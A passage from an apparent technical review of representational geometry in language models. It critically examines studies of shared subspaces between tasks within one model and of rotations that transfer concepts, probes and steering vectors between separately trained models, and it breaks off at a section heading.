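For two directions in activation space, the counterpart is uᵀΣv, because activations stretch in the opposite way. Adding u to an activation changes each token's score by g · u, and uᵀΣv is the covariance, over the vocabulary, between the changes that u and v produce. Two directions are therefore perpendicular under this inner product if the changes they make to token scores are uncorrelated. To use it for overlap or Procrustes alignment, we multiply every activation by Σ^½ and then proceed as usual.

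Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps carry concepts from one language to another. They computed Σ separately for each language's tokens, whitened the vectors with Σ^−½, fitted a rotation, and undid the whitening for the target language. As a control, they applied the same amounts of stretching along random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, neither version was noticeably better than plain Procrustes alignment, which uses no whitening. The real version beat it in 50.3% of cases and the random version in 51.0%, with an average gain in cosine of about 0.001 for both.

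The result is evidence against this method, but not necessarily against Park and colleagues' theory. Acharya and colleagues extract their concept vectors from final-layer activations, for which the theory implies Σ^½ rather than the Σ^−½ they used. With Σ^−½, the inner product would change if we stretched the activations and compensated in the unembedding vectors, whereas a causal inner product should stay the same.

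Another of their findings fits the theory better. Concept directions in activation space lay mostly where the unembedding vectors vary little. Starting with the highest-variance directions, one had to include enough to account for 93% of the unembedding variance before capturing half of a concept vector's squared length, compared with 76% for a random vector. Differences between unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern. In Park and colleagues' framework, an unembedding direction g corresponds to the activation direction Σ⁻¹g. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shifts weight towards low-variance directions, so one would expect this kind of contrast.

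A more serious objection is that the predicted right angles also appear for nonsense categories. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine between two tokens' whitened vectors averages about 1/4,096, whatever the tokens mean, so almost any two directions built from separate sets of words will be nearly perpendicular.

The same applies to hierarchies. In later work, Park and colleagues predict that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the direction for "animal". But a category of 100 unrelated words, with 20 of them as a subcategory, also produces this right angle if the words' whitened vectors are treated as perpendicular unit vectors. The category's mean then has an inner product of 0.01 with both itself and the subcategory's mean, so the step between the two means is perpendicular to the category's mean. Right angles between real concepts are informative only if nonsense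 categories of the same size do not produce them, or if related concepts depart from them in the way the theory predicts.

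## Do representations inside one network share directions, or only shape?

Within one layer of one network, we can compute the overlap between two concept subspaces without fitting a map first. Researchers have done this for languages, arithmetic tasks, semantic domains, concept hierarchies and multiple-choice questions. The subspaces for tasks that need the same calculation overlap well above chance, while those for most unrelated domains seem to be separate. We have less evidence about shape because few of these studies tested it.

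### The same number in two languages

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to do arithmetic modulo 113 (counting returns to 0 after 112) in two artificial languages. Each language has its own tokens for the numbers in both questions and answers, so the two languages share only the layers in between. No training example links a number in one language to the same number in the other.

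For each answer from 0 to 112, they averaged the 128-dimensional final activations over all problems with that answer. They centred the 113 averages within each language and took the first eight principal components as that language's answer subspace. They did this for 20 models, each of which solved at least 98% of held-out problems correctly.

In models that learned only addition, the cosine between matching answers averaged 0.015, but the two subspaces nearly coincided. The mean cosine of their principal angles was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces and 0.216 for subspaces from separately trained models. The contrast is sharper in subspace overlap, which averages the squared cosines. That average must lie between 0.944² (0.89) and 0.944, while its expected value for random subspaces is 8/128, or 0.06.

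The models also use the shared subspace. When Riemenschneider and Frank estimated the answer subspace from one language and removed it from the other language's final activations, accuracy fell by 99 percentage points. Removing a subspace from a separately trained model lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Even so, decoding one language's answers with the other's output tokens gave the right number 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

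The explanation is that addition modulo 113 has symmetries. We can multiply every number by a constant k, add a constant δ to both inputs, and adjust the answers to match:

(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ

There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers that keep every equation true. Getting the sums right therefore doesn't favour using the same labelling for both languages.

These relabellings correspond to the turned and doubled weekday rings. Small transformers that learn addition modulo 113 place the numbers on several circles, with number x at angle 2πfx/113 on the circle of frequency f. Adding a constant to every answer turns each circle within its own plane, and multiplying every answer by k changes the frequency from f to kf. As with the weekday rings, the overlap is 1 in both cases, but only the turn is guaranteed to keep the Procrustes similarity at 1. A matched cosine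 of 0.015 with a high overlap is consistent with either relabelling, and Riemenschneider and Frank did not measure shape.

The subtraction results give a partial clue. In subtraction the δ cancels, so only multiplication by k remains, and that leaves zero where it is. In models that learned only subtraction, the cosine for the answer zero was 0.907, while the average for the other 112 answers was −0.016. The doubled weekday ring has the same pattern. Sunday, which is day 0, matches itself perfectly, and the other six cosines sum to −1. With 113 numbers instead of seven days, the others would average −1/112, or −0.009. But a mirror image of each circle would also leave zero in place and give the same average, and its Procrustes similarity would be 1.

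Riemenschneider and Frank then added a second task, choosing the larger of two numbers. This task depends on the ordinary order of the numbers, so only the original labelling works for both tasks. The matched cosine rose to 0.843. Learning a second copy of addition did not produce this rise, which rules out extra training examples as the cause.

To see whether these differences matter for transfer, they trained a classifier in one language to detect a particular answer and tested it in the other, where guessing would score 50%:

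| Tasks the model learned | Mean cosine between subspaces | Matched cosine | Transfer for answer 0 | Transfer for answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.944 | 0.015 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition, two copies | 0.928 | 0.003 | 49% | 55% |
| Subtraction | 0.889 | −0.008 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.855 | 0.039 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and maximum | 0.924 | 0.843 | 78% | 77% |

The subspaces are similarly close in all five rows, so their overlap can't predict which classifiers transfer. The matched cosine for the particular answer predicts this much better. In the two subtraction rows, the cosine for the answer zero alone was 0.907 and 0.792, but averaging over all answers hides this alignment. Transfer followed the same pattern with the transformer frozen and only the classifier trained, so the alignment existed before the classifier was trained.

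A change to the architecture supports the symmetry explanation. In the original models, a number has separate vectors as an input and as an answer, so the inputs can shift by δ and the answers by 2δ. Riemenschneider and Frank made each language use the same vectors for both. The two shifts must then be equal, so δ must be zero and addition also leaves zero in place. With this change, one language's output tokens identified the other's zero in 35 of 40 tests (20 models, each read in two directions), up from 1 of 40.

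However, a high matched cosine doesn't guarantee that one language's output tokens can correctly identify the other's answers. In the models that learned addition and maximum, they did so only 12.5% of the time. The models in the last row are also a selected group, because 52 of the 72 training runs fell below the 98% threshold, though most missed it only slightly.

### Months, weekdays and sums

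In a full-sized language model, the tasks that share directions can be more surprising. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by moving around the calendar circle that Engels and colleagues had found. They also gave it similar questions about weekdays and hours, as well as ordinary additions.

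Distributed alignment search identified the relevant subspaces. This method learns a small set of perpendicular directions by copying an activation's coordinates along them from one prompt into another, and adjusting the directions until the copy changes the model's answer in the intended way. For example, if the subspace holds the answer, copying from "three months after January" into "one month after July" should change the answer from August to April.

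Feucht and colleagues ran the search separately for each task at the last token of the prompt. At layer 18, the answer subspaces had eight dimensions each for months and weekdays, and 16 each for hours and addition. Copying within these subspaces had the intended effect on 85% of test pairs for months and at least 94% for the other tasks.

Around layers 16 to 20, the mean cosine between different tasks' answer subspaces rose well above the level for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. That baseline is probably too low, because the search started from directions within the principal components that explain 90% of the variance. Unrelated subspaces found this way could also overlap more than uniformly random ones. A covariance-matched null would be a fairer comparison.

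Their patching experiments are better evidence that the tasks share a representation. They took the activation for "6+8=" and copied its coordinates in the two tasks' combined answer subspaces into a prompt about months. If the model represents months the same way as ordinary sums, it should treat 14 as the fourteenth month and answer "February". Copying from addition had the predicted effect at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the patched answers were about as accurate as the model's ordinary answers.

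The reverse experiment recovers the sum that the model computes before converting it to a month. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. Across month prompts, more than 60% of the answers were the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none were months. The copy kept 3 and 15 distinct, although both correspond to March.

Because nobody fitted a rotation between the tasks, these experiments test whether the representations have the same orientation within a shared plane, which overlap does not measure. If months and sums occupied the same plane but one were rotated relative to the other, copying would have produced the wrong number. Weekdays have this kind of mismatch. Copying from weekday prompts into addition gave answers consistently four too high if Monday counts as 1, so a sum of 6 came out as 10. Feucht and colleagues suggest this happens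 because weekdays have no standard numbering, but they acknowledge that they do not understand how the model numbers them.

The tasks share a set of circles, found in the activations at layer 18, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal addition. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 4 and 14 share a position, even though they stand for different months. The calendar circle isn't part of this shared arrangement. One was present at the token for the month or weekday named in the question, but probes could not reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

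Some of the same neurons produce these circles in every task. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, whose output lay largely in the answer subspace for addition. Switching them off lowered addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. All but one of the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

They also trained probes to find the circles in addition prompts, then used the probes' directions to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. The result supports the idea that these tasks share directions, but the need for such a large change suggests that the circles alone don't fully control the answer.

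Whether two concepts share directions can depend on the layer and token position as well as the concepts. Comparing months and weekdays at the tokens that name them would miss their shared representation of sums, which appears at later tokens and in deeper layers.

### Domains with mostly separate subspaces

Two other studies of Llama-3.1-8B compare domains that have less in common. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave the model short descriptions from five domains:

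- the order of variables ("x is greater than z")
- objects on a grid
- people who follow or help each other
- family trees
- metro maps

For each domain, they trained a linear map from the activations to a smaller space, so that the distance between two entities would reflect how many relations separate them and the direction between them would reflect the type of relation. For example, "left of" would have one direction and "above" another. In the middle layers, the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.80 for distances and 0.50 to 0.70 for relation types. In a model with random weights, both correlations were close to zero.

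They then converted each domain's relation directions back to activation space and compared their spans by the mean squared cosine. The spans of most pairs of domains overlapped little. The clear exception was space and order, whose spans overlapped strongly.

Order has one type of relation, so its subspace is a line, and the spatial grid has two, so its subspace is a plane. For a random line and plane in 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. We would therefore expect near-zero overlaps between unrelated domains, so the overlap between space and order is the more informative finding. It shows that part of the direction for "greater than" lies in the spatial plane. It doesn't show whether "greater" goes with "right", "above", "left" or "below", because the overlap ignores both the position within the plane and the sign. The cosines between the individual relation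 directions would show this.

Estimation error may account for some of the separation between the other domains. Each probe learned from only 30 different structures. The probes could also use up to 512 dimensions, although about 32 were enough for most of their performance. A split-half comparison within one domain would show how much separation estimation error produces.

Diego-Simón and colleagues did not compare shapes between domains. They could have compared the shape for objects on a grid with the shape for people who follow or help each other. The same procedure generated both sets of structures, so an object and a person at the same grid position would form a matched pair. The comparison would have to use the original activations, because training pushed the probe's output towards a grid in both domains.

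In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies in five domains: places (for example, Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia), people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each hierarchy, they fitted a linear map W that approximates how the model turns its activation for the child ("Osaka") into its activation for the parent ("Japan") at a later layer.

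The singular value decomposition of W gives the directions in the child's activation that most affect the predicted parent. These directions span the subspace for that domain and level. Sakata and colleagues compared subspaces by the mean squared cosine and found consistently lower overlap between domains than within them. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used maps of rank 160. Random subspaces of that size have an expected overlap of 160/4,096, or about 0.04.

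They also tested whether maps transfer between domains. They used a map to derive a direction for each parent, such as "part of France". They could then classify a place by finding the parent whose direction best matched its activation. They could also try to change the model's answer, for example by subtracting the France direction and adding the Germany direction to make the model place Paris in Germany.

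Within a domain, classification accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations, and the interventions succeeded 35% to 67% of the time. When the map came from a different domain, classification remained fairly accurate for many pairs of domains, but the interventions succeeded much less often, and for some pairs almost never. This could happen if information about parents is readable along many directions but the model uses only some of them to answer. The gap also means that a classifier's success in a second domain isn't good evidence that the model uses the same directions in both.

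Each map came from only eight training examples, although the results are averages over five random selections. The lower overlap between domains could partly reflect the choice of examples, but the failed interventions suggest that the domains do differ.

Sakata and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains, even though the subspaces are separate. They could not use Procrustes alignment, CKA or RSA, because these methods need matched pairs of points and no animal corresponds to Osaka. Instead they used persistent homology, which does not need matched pairs. It involves gradually enlarging a ball around every point and recording the radii at which clusters merge and loops appear and disappear. The Wasserstein distance between two such records measures how different the sets of points are.

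In Llama-3.1-8B, distances between hierarchical domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5. Distances between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews or programming questions, were about 4.3.

This is a much weaker kind of similarity than a good Procrustes fit. Persistent homology ignores labels, so the original weekday ring and the doubled ring, which have a Procrustes similarity of 0, would count as identical. Similar scores for places and organisms therefore don't show that the branches of the two hierarchies have corresponding positions.

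The comparison with ordinary nouns also has a problem, because the two sets of points were processed differently. Sakata and colleagues used activations taken directly from the model for the nouns, but for the hierarchies they used parent directions, which they had calculated with a learned map, averaged over examples and scaled to length 1. Persistent homology depends on distances, so this processing alone could make the hierarchical domains resemble one another more than they resemble the nouns. Repeating the analysis with randomly assigned parents would show how much of the similarity comes from the hierarchy.

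### Perpendicular subspaces with correlated contents

A language model sometimes gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question even though a classifier can predict the correct one from its activations. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear classifiers on the same activations, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model chooses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58.8% correctly, while the first classifier reached 80.1%.

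Each classifier's weight vectors span a subspace with at most one dimension per option. Park, Pyun and Jo compared the two subspaces on the three benchmarks with the largest differences between the correct-answer classifier and the model. The mean principal angle was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in later layers. Random subspaces had a mean angle of 88.7°.

An angle of 60° to 80° is far from chance in thousands of dimensions. The overlap would be 0.25 if all the principal angles were 60° and 0.03 if they were all 80°, while random four-dimensional subspaces would have an expected overlap of about 0.001. The two subspaces therefore share a modest part of their directions in the middle layers and almost none in the later ones.

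Park, Pyun and Jo also projected the activations onto each subspace and compared the two sets of projections with CKA. The scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 even where the angles were close to 90°. Random subspaces scored at most about 0.2.

These results are compatible because perpendicular directions can carry correlated information. Suppose a model represents the plausibility of option A along one axis and its tendency to choose A along a perpendicular axis. If the model usually chooses plausible options, activations far along the first axis will usually be far along the second. For two directions, CKA is the squared correlation between the coordinates along them, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a CKA of 0.64 even though the overlap is 0.

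The overlap between two subspaces depends on Q_AᵀQ_B, where Q_A and Q_B are their bases. The covariance between the coordinates in the two subspaces is Q_AᵀCQ_B, where C is the covariance of the activations. If the activations varied equally in every direction, C would be a multiple of the identity, and coordinates in perpendicular subspaces would always be uncorrelated. Real activations vary more in some directions than others, so the covariance between the coordinates can be large even when the subspaces are perpendicular.

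Some correlation would arise here just because the correct option and the chosen one are often the same. Suppose each of four options is equally common, one subspace records only the correct-answer classifier's choice, and the other records only the model's choice. If they agree on a share q of the questions and disagree evenly otherwise, CKA is

((4q − 1)/3)²

On the three benchmarks, the classifier and the model agreed on 54% to 70% of the questions. That agreement alone would give a CKA of 0.15 to 0.35. The measured scores are higher, so the two projections have more in common than the top choice, perhaps because the same wrong options score highly in both. But a score of 0.4 would not be much evidence of this additional similarity.

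The angles also depend partly on the labels. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B answers 90.9% correctly, so the two classifiers learn from almost the same labels and will tend to have similar weights. Park, Pyun and Jo report that the subspaces diverge more on benchmarks where the correct-answer classifier and the model disagree more. Part of that relationship follows from how they constructed the subspaces. It is harder to explain why the angle rises with depth this way, because the questions and labels are the same at every layer.

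They tested whether the prediction subspace affects the answers by editing the activations so that their coordinates in that subspace match those in the subspace for correct answers, while changing other directions as little as possible. This raised accuracy, which suggests that the later layers use the prediction subspace. The gain doesn't show that a rotation would carry one subspace's contents onto the other's, because a CKA below 1 means that the two sets of projections differ in shape.

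### Which studies measure both?

Chericoni and colleagues' study of recordings from the human hippocampus comes closer to a full comparison than most of the language-model studies, because it also tested for linear maps between subspaces that barely overlapped. The map between the two prey fitted far better than the map from the player to the prey that the player wasn't chasing, a difference that overlap alone would have missed. The studies of semantic domains and hierarchies did not run this test, so their low-overlap subspaces could have either a close linear relationship or a weak one. Replacing the linear map with a rotation would make this a test of shape.

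| Study | Representations compared | Test of shared directions | Test of shared shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemenschneider and Frank | Numbers in two languages | Mean cosine, matched cosine | None |
| Feucht and colleagues | Months, weekdays, hours and sums | Mean cosine, patching | Only indirectly, through patching |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Five semantic domains | Mean squared cosine | None |
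| Sakata and colleagues | Five concept hierarchies | Mean squared cosine | Persistent homology, without matched pairs |
| Park, Pyun and Jo | Correct and chosen answers | Mean principal angle | CKA |
| Chericoni and colleagues | Positions of the player and the prey | Alignment index | Linear map, not restricted to a rotation |

Of the language-model studies in the table, only the one on multiple-choice questions measures both overlap and shape on matched points, and none uses Procrustes alignment. *Fair Fact-Checking* fits a rotation between languages inside one model but doesn't measure their overlap. Piwek and colleagues measured both the angle between planes and the rotation within them, but in small recurrent networks.

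The bilingual arithmetic models would be well suited to filling this gap, because each of the 113 answers has an exact counterpart in the other language. If the Procrustes similarity were high in the models that learned only addition, rotating one language's activations onto the other's should let classifiers trained on one language work on the other. If it were low, the two languages would share a subspace but arrange the numbers differently within it, and no rotation could make the classifiers transfer reliably.

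## Can a rotation carry a concept from one language model to another?

Researchers test an alignment map between two separately trained language models by applying it to a concept that was not used to fit the map, then checking whether the result has the same effect in the receiving model as that model's own representation of the concept. This is a harder test than computing a Procrustes similarity, which measures the fit on the same points used to find the rotation.

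### Four kinds of map

The maps in use differ in how much of the source model's shape they can change:

| Map | Result for a source activation x | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | xW, with WᵀW = I | No lengths or angles |
| Whitened rotation | x C_A^−½ R C_B^½ | Lengths along each model's own principal directions |
| Affine map | xM + b | All lengths and angles |
| Small neural network | f(x) | Anything, including bending straight lines into curves |

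In the whitened rotation, C_A and C_B are the covariances of the activations in the source and receiving models. The first step evens out the source's variance, R rotates the result, and the last step gives it the receiving model's pattern of variance. This map can correct for differences in how strongly the two models use the same patterns, but because the matched pairs determine only R, they can't be used to stretch one particular concept to fit.

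The more a map can change a shape, the weaker a good fit is as evidence that the two models share one. A rotation can carry the weekday ring X onto the moved ring. If the receiving model had stretched the ring into an ellipse, an exact fit would require a whitened rotation or an affine map. Only the neural network could carry X onto the doubled ring, because the coordinates of those two rings are uncorrelated and the best affine map would send every day to the centre.

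More flexible maps also need more data. For two models with 768 coordinates each, a rotation has 294,528 free parameters, an affine map has 590,592, and a network with one hidden layer of the same width has about 1.18 million. Ridge regression reduces the risk of overfitting a linear or affine map by penalizing large weights.

Rotations also carry readouts and steering vectors in the same way. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the map from model A to model B carries it directly. To use A's readout on one of B's activations, we first carry the activation back to A. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore transfers readouts with the transpose of the map from B to A. For a rotation, that transpose equals the map from A to B. But if the map from A to B stretches the first axis by three, the direction (1, 1) becomes (3, 1) as a steering vector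 and (0.33, 1) as a readout, with a cosine of only 0.6 between them.

Even within one model, the best direction for reading a concept (probing) may not be the best for changing it (steering). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that the best steering direction was closer to the difference between class means than the best probing direction was. A map between models may therefore pass a probing test but fail a steering test, or the reverse.

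### Rotating between single-language models

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues compared three of these maps on language models that had each learned only one language. Their main models, from the Goldfish family, share a 125-million-parameter architecture, but each has its own vocabulary and training text. In samples from the eight non-English training sets, at most 0.1% of lines were in English, so leaked English text is unlikely to explain a match.

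For each of the 36 pairs of the nine languages, Zhou and colleagues used about 5,000 sentences with translations, and represented each sentence by a weighted average of its token activations. They fitted the maps on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. A retrieval was correct if the mapped activation had a higher cosine similarity with its own translation than with any other candidate. In the harder version, the candidates also included the sentences used in the fit.

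| Map | Retrieval | Harder retrieval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 0.814 | 0.663 | 0.439 |
| Neural network | 0.809 | 0.643 | 0.456 |
| No map | 0.002 | 0.000 | 2.258 |

In the final layer, the rotation beat the affine map on the harder retrieval test for all 36 pairs, although the affine map had a lower squared error for every pair. The rotation did better in the middle layers, where it found the correct French sentence for 98% of the English sentences, even with the larger set of candidates.

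### Why lower error can mean worse retrieval

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fits optimise something different from what the test measures. All three fits minimise squared error, but retrieval depends on direction, and only the rotation has to preserve angles.

Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 in both models, and a correlation of 0.4 between them. Copying the source model's value gives an average squared error of 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the mean. Multiplying the value by 0.4 first lowers the error to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Regression therefore shrinks the coordinates it can't predict well.

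Those coordinates may be the ones that tell similar sentences apart. Suppose the correct translation lies at (3, 1), a similar sentence lies at (3, 0.2), and the second coordinate is the hard one to predict. If the rotation gives (3, 0.8), the result is 3.5° from the correct sentence and 11.1° from the wrong one. Shrinking the second coordinate by the same factor of 0.4 gives (3, 0.32), which is 12.3° from the correct sentence and only 2.3° from the wrong one.

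The rotation's remaining errors are consistent with this account. Zhou and colleagues examined them for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The receiving model's activations effectively occupied only 43 to 67 of the 768 dimensions, but 68% to 73% of the squared error lay outside the model's 50 strongest directions. A regression can remove much of that error by predicting small values along those weaker directions.

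If two models differed only by a rotation and independent noise, regression would still lower the error by shrinking the noisy coordinates, so the affine map's lower error is not good evidence that the models differ by a stretch. The 89% retrieval rate doesn't show that they differ only by a rotation either, because a map can still have a fair amount of error when it picks the right sentence out of about a thousand.

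The match also tended to be weaker between languages with less similar syntax. CKA between the final layers was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Zhou and colleagues extended the CKA measurements to five models from different research groups, each with roughly a billion parameters. CKA averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences. They didn't fit rotations between those models, so the retrieval results come only from models with a common design.

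### Does the receiving model use the result?

An activation can land close to the right point without having the right effect on the receiving model. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect with activation patching, using facts about capital cities:

1. They gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its activations at the last token of the country's name.
2. They rotated these activations, using a separate rotation for each layer.
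3. They gave the German model the same prompt in German about a different country, say Italy, and replaced its activations at the country's name with the rotated ones, from an early layer through to the last.
4. They counted a success if "Paris" became more likely as the German model's answer.

The rotations came from the sentence averages, with no further fitting, so this test involves a different task and a different kind of position in the text. They ran it from English into five languages, with 870 pairs of countries for each:

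| Source of the replacement activations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receiving model's own activations for the other country | 76–98% |
| English activations, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random activations with the English model's mean and covariance | about 50% |
| English activations, not rotated | below 50% |

The first row shows how well the intervention works when no map is needed, so it serves as a ceiling. For German, the ceiling was 98% and the rotated activations reached 85%. Chance is 50%, so the rotation recovered 35 of the 48 percentage points above chance, or 73%. An affine map did worse than the rotation on this test too.

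The success rate is easy to overinterpret. It counts any increase in the probability of "Paris", so a success doesn't mean that the model answered "Paris". For each language, Zhou and colleagues also started patching at whichever layer best separated the real patches from the controls.

The controls also leave open the possibility that replacing Italy with *any* other country could make "Rome" less likely and so raise the probability of every other capital, including Paris. The random activations don't rule this out, because they are in the English model's coordinates and may not resemble any country's activations in the German model. Substituting the rotated activations for a third country, such as Japan, and measuring the change in the probability of "Paris" would show how much of the effect depends on the specific country.

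The rotation from English to German also worked for other kinds of fact. It outperformed the random activations on capitals and all six other relations, and the confidence intervals were clearly separated for the four relations with the most examples.

### Comparing what directions do

Murphy and Brostow, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked for shared shape in how a model's activations affect its output. They used the Jacobian lens, which gives every word a vector at a chosen layer. Computing the vectors takes three steps:

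1. Measure how a small change to the activation at one position changes the final-layer activation at that position and every later one. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. Sum the Jacobians over the later positions and average over many positions and texts. Call the result J.
3. Take the vector u that the model multiplies with its final activation to score the word, and compute v = Jᵀu.

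Adding a small vector δ to the activations changes the word's score by about v · δ on average, before the final normalisation. A small change of a given length therefore raises the score most when it points along v. A Procrustes fit can use a model's v vectors, one per word, in the same way as the model's activations.

Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, including Llama, Pythia and Qwen. Each fit used 6,000 words that were single tokens in every model, and the test used 300 held-out words with different stems. They rotated a held-out word's vector into the receiving model's space, added it to that model's activations, and compared the effect with that of the model's own vector for the word.

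They paid particular attention to side effects. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than it raises an unrelated word. For 2,499 words other than the target, they computed the rank correlation between the changes that the two vectors produced:

| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
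| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation's correlation is 92% as high as ridge regression's, and whitening closes most of the gap. So most of ridge's advantage comes from rescaling that can be computed from each model separately, and very little comes from stretching that depends on which words are matched across the models.

As with the single-language models, the best map depends on the measure. In the middle layers, the rotated vector made the target word the receiving model's top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the ridge-mapped vector and 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector.

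The two models are less alike in shape than these correlations might suggest. The Procrustes similarity between the fitted vectors in late layers was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words. Even if the fit can also rescale the vectors, a similarity of 0.77 leaves 41% of the variance unexplained. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vectors and compared the side effects across models, the correlation was only 0.44 to 0.51.

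*From Stories to Features* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares concept vectors in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 9B by listing the 20 words that each vector promotes most. Two models' lists for the same concept had an average overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words) of 0.028, or about one shared word in 20. Counting only English content words and matching them by stem raised this to about two. Both figures are well above chance. But the overlap was no higher for the concepts whose similarities to other concepts were most consistent across the models.

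Murphy and Brostow tested a rotation on concepts much less like the data used to fit it. They fitted the rotation on activations for isolated words, then used it to carry vectors for seven behavioural traits, extracted from whole replies, between instruction-tuned models. On average, the rotated vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own trait vectors (confidence interval 38% to 78%).

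### Why might a rotation be enough?

Murphy and Brostow start by proving that the normalisation layers fix the angles inside each model. They show that no change to the weights can make up for a stretch.

Suppose we replace every activation h with Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, and try to compensate by changing the weights. The simplest kind of normalisation layer divides h by its length, up to a constant factor. For the compensation to work, a single matrix T must turn the old normalised activation into the new one for every h.

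We can see why a stretch fails by letting M triple the first axis:

- The activation (1, 0) becomes (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0), so T must leave the first axis alone.
- The activation (0, 1) doesn't change, so T must leave the second axis alone too.
- T is therefore the identity, but (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), and its normalised version moves from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.95, 0.32).

No matrix T satisfies all three conditions. The general proof is also short. Write the condition as Mh/‖Mh‖ = Th/‖h‖ and multiply both sides by M⁻¹ and ‖h‖. This gives

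M⁻¹Th = (‖h‖/‖Mh‖) h

The matrix M⁻¹T therefore sends every vector to a multiple of itself. Because the matrix is linear, the multiple must be the same for all vectors, so ‖h‖/‖Mh‖ is a constant. M then changes every length by the same factor, which makes it a rotation or reflection, possibly with an overall change of scale.

Another common kind of normalisation layer also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. It allows one more change, a shift along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but the shift does not affect the angles between Jacobian-lens vectors.

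The argument shows that the angles inside each model are fixed, but not that two models have the same angles. One model could arrange the weekdays in the original ring and another in the doubled ring, and normalisation would fix both arrangements equally firmly. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge this limit and conjecture that the angles match because models converge. If models trained on the same world recover the same relations between concepts, their Gram matrices will agree, and their representations can then differ only by a rotation.

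They also trained small image classifiers with a different function in place of the normalisation layers. Relative to ridge regression, the rotation did at least as well in these classifiers as in those with normalisation. However, like normalisation, the replacement function rules out stretching one axis relative to another, so this experiment doesn't show whether such restrictions matter.

### From text to images

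A language model and an image model have much less in common than two language models do, and the rotation works less consistently between them. Murphy and Brostow tried three kinds of receiving model.

The first was Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. They fitted a rotation on 1,446 words and used it to map the difference between the vectors for two held-out words, such as "elephant" minus "dog". They then added the result to the vectors for the patches of a photograph of a dog. The model named the new object 87% of the time, compared with 99% when they used the model's own difference vector. When they added the mapped vector to only one half of a picture with a dog on each side, the model named the new object for that half alone in 92% of cases.

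The vector probably works partly by pushing the model towards the new word regardless of the picture, because the same vector made the model name the new object in 26% of plain grey images. The result also doesn't depend entirely on the source being a language model. Vectors from GloVe, an older method that learns from how often words occur together, succeeded 51% of the time after rotation.

The choice of vectors can determine whether the shapes match at all. Before fitting any map, Murphy and Brostow checked whether words that were similar in a language model were also similar in Qwen3-VL's image component. The correlation was 0.07 with ordinary activations, within the range for shuffled words, and 0.33 with Jacobian-lens vectors, well above that range.

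The second receiver was SDXL, which generates images from text. Rotated vectors replaced the object in the prompt with the intended one in 55% of images, compared with 66% for vectors mapped by ridge regression and 89% for SDXL's own vectors. On a broader set of 229 objects, the rates fell to 26% for rotation and 32% for ridge regression.

Both of these models learned from images paired with text, and that training could have aligned them with language models. The third test avoids this by using 19 image classifiers that had learned only to assign numbered categories to pictures. The category names served only to match each category with a word. In all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, a vector from the language model raised the odds of the intended category, typically by a factor of about 20.

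However, that was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector on a logarithmic scale. In the other direction, from classifiers to language models, the figure was 20%. Ridge regression reached 27% and 23%, so the rotation captured most of what a linear map could transfer, though that was not much. Two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related categories. The intended category rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The vectors therefore carried the general kind of object more reliably than the specific one.

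### Small models, large models and stitching

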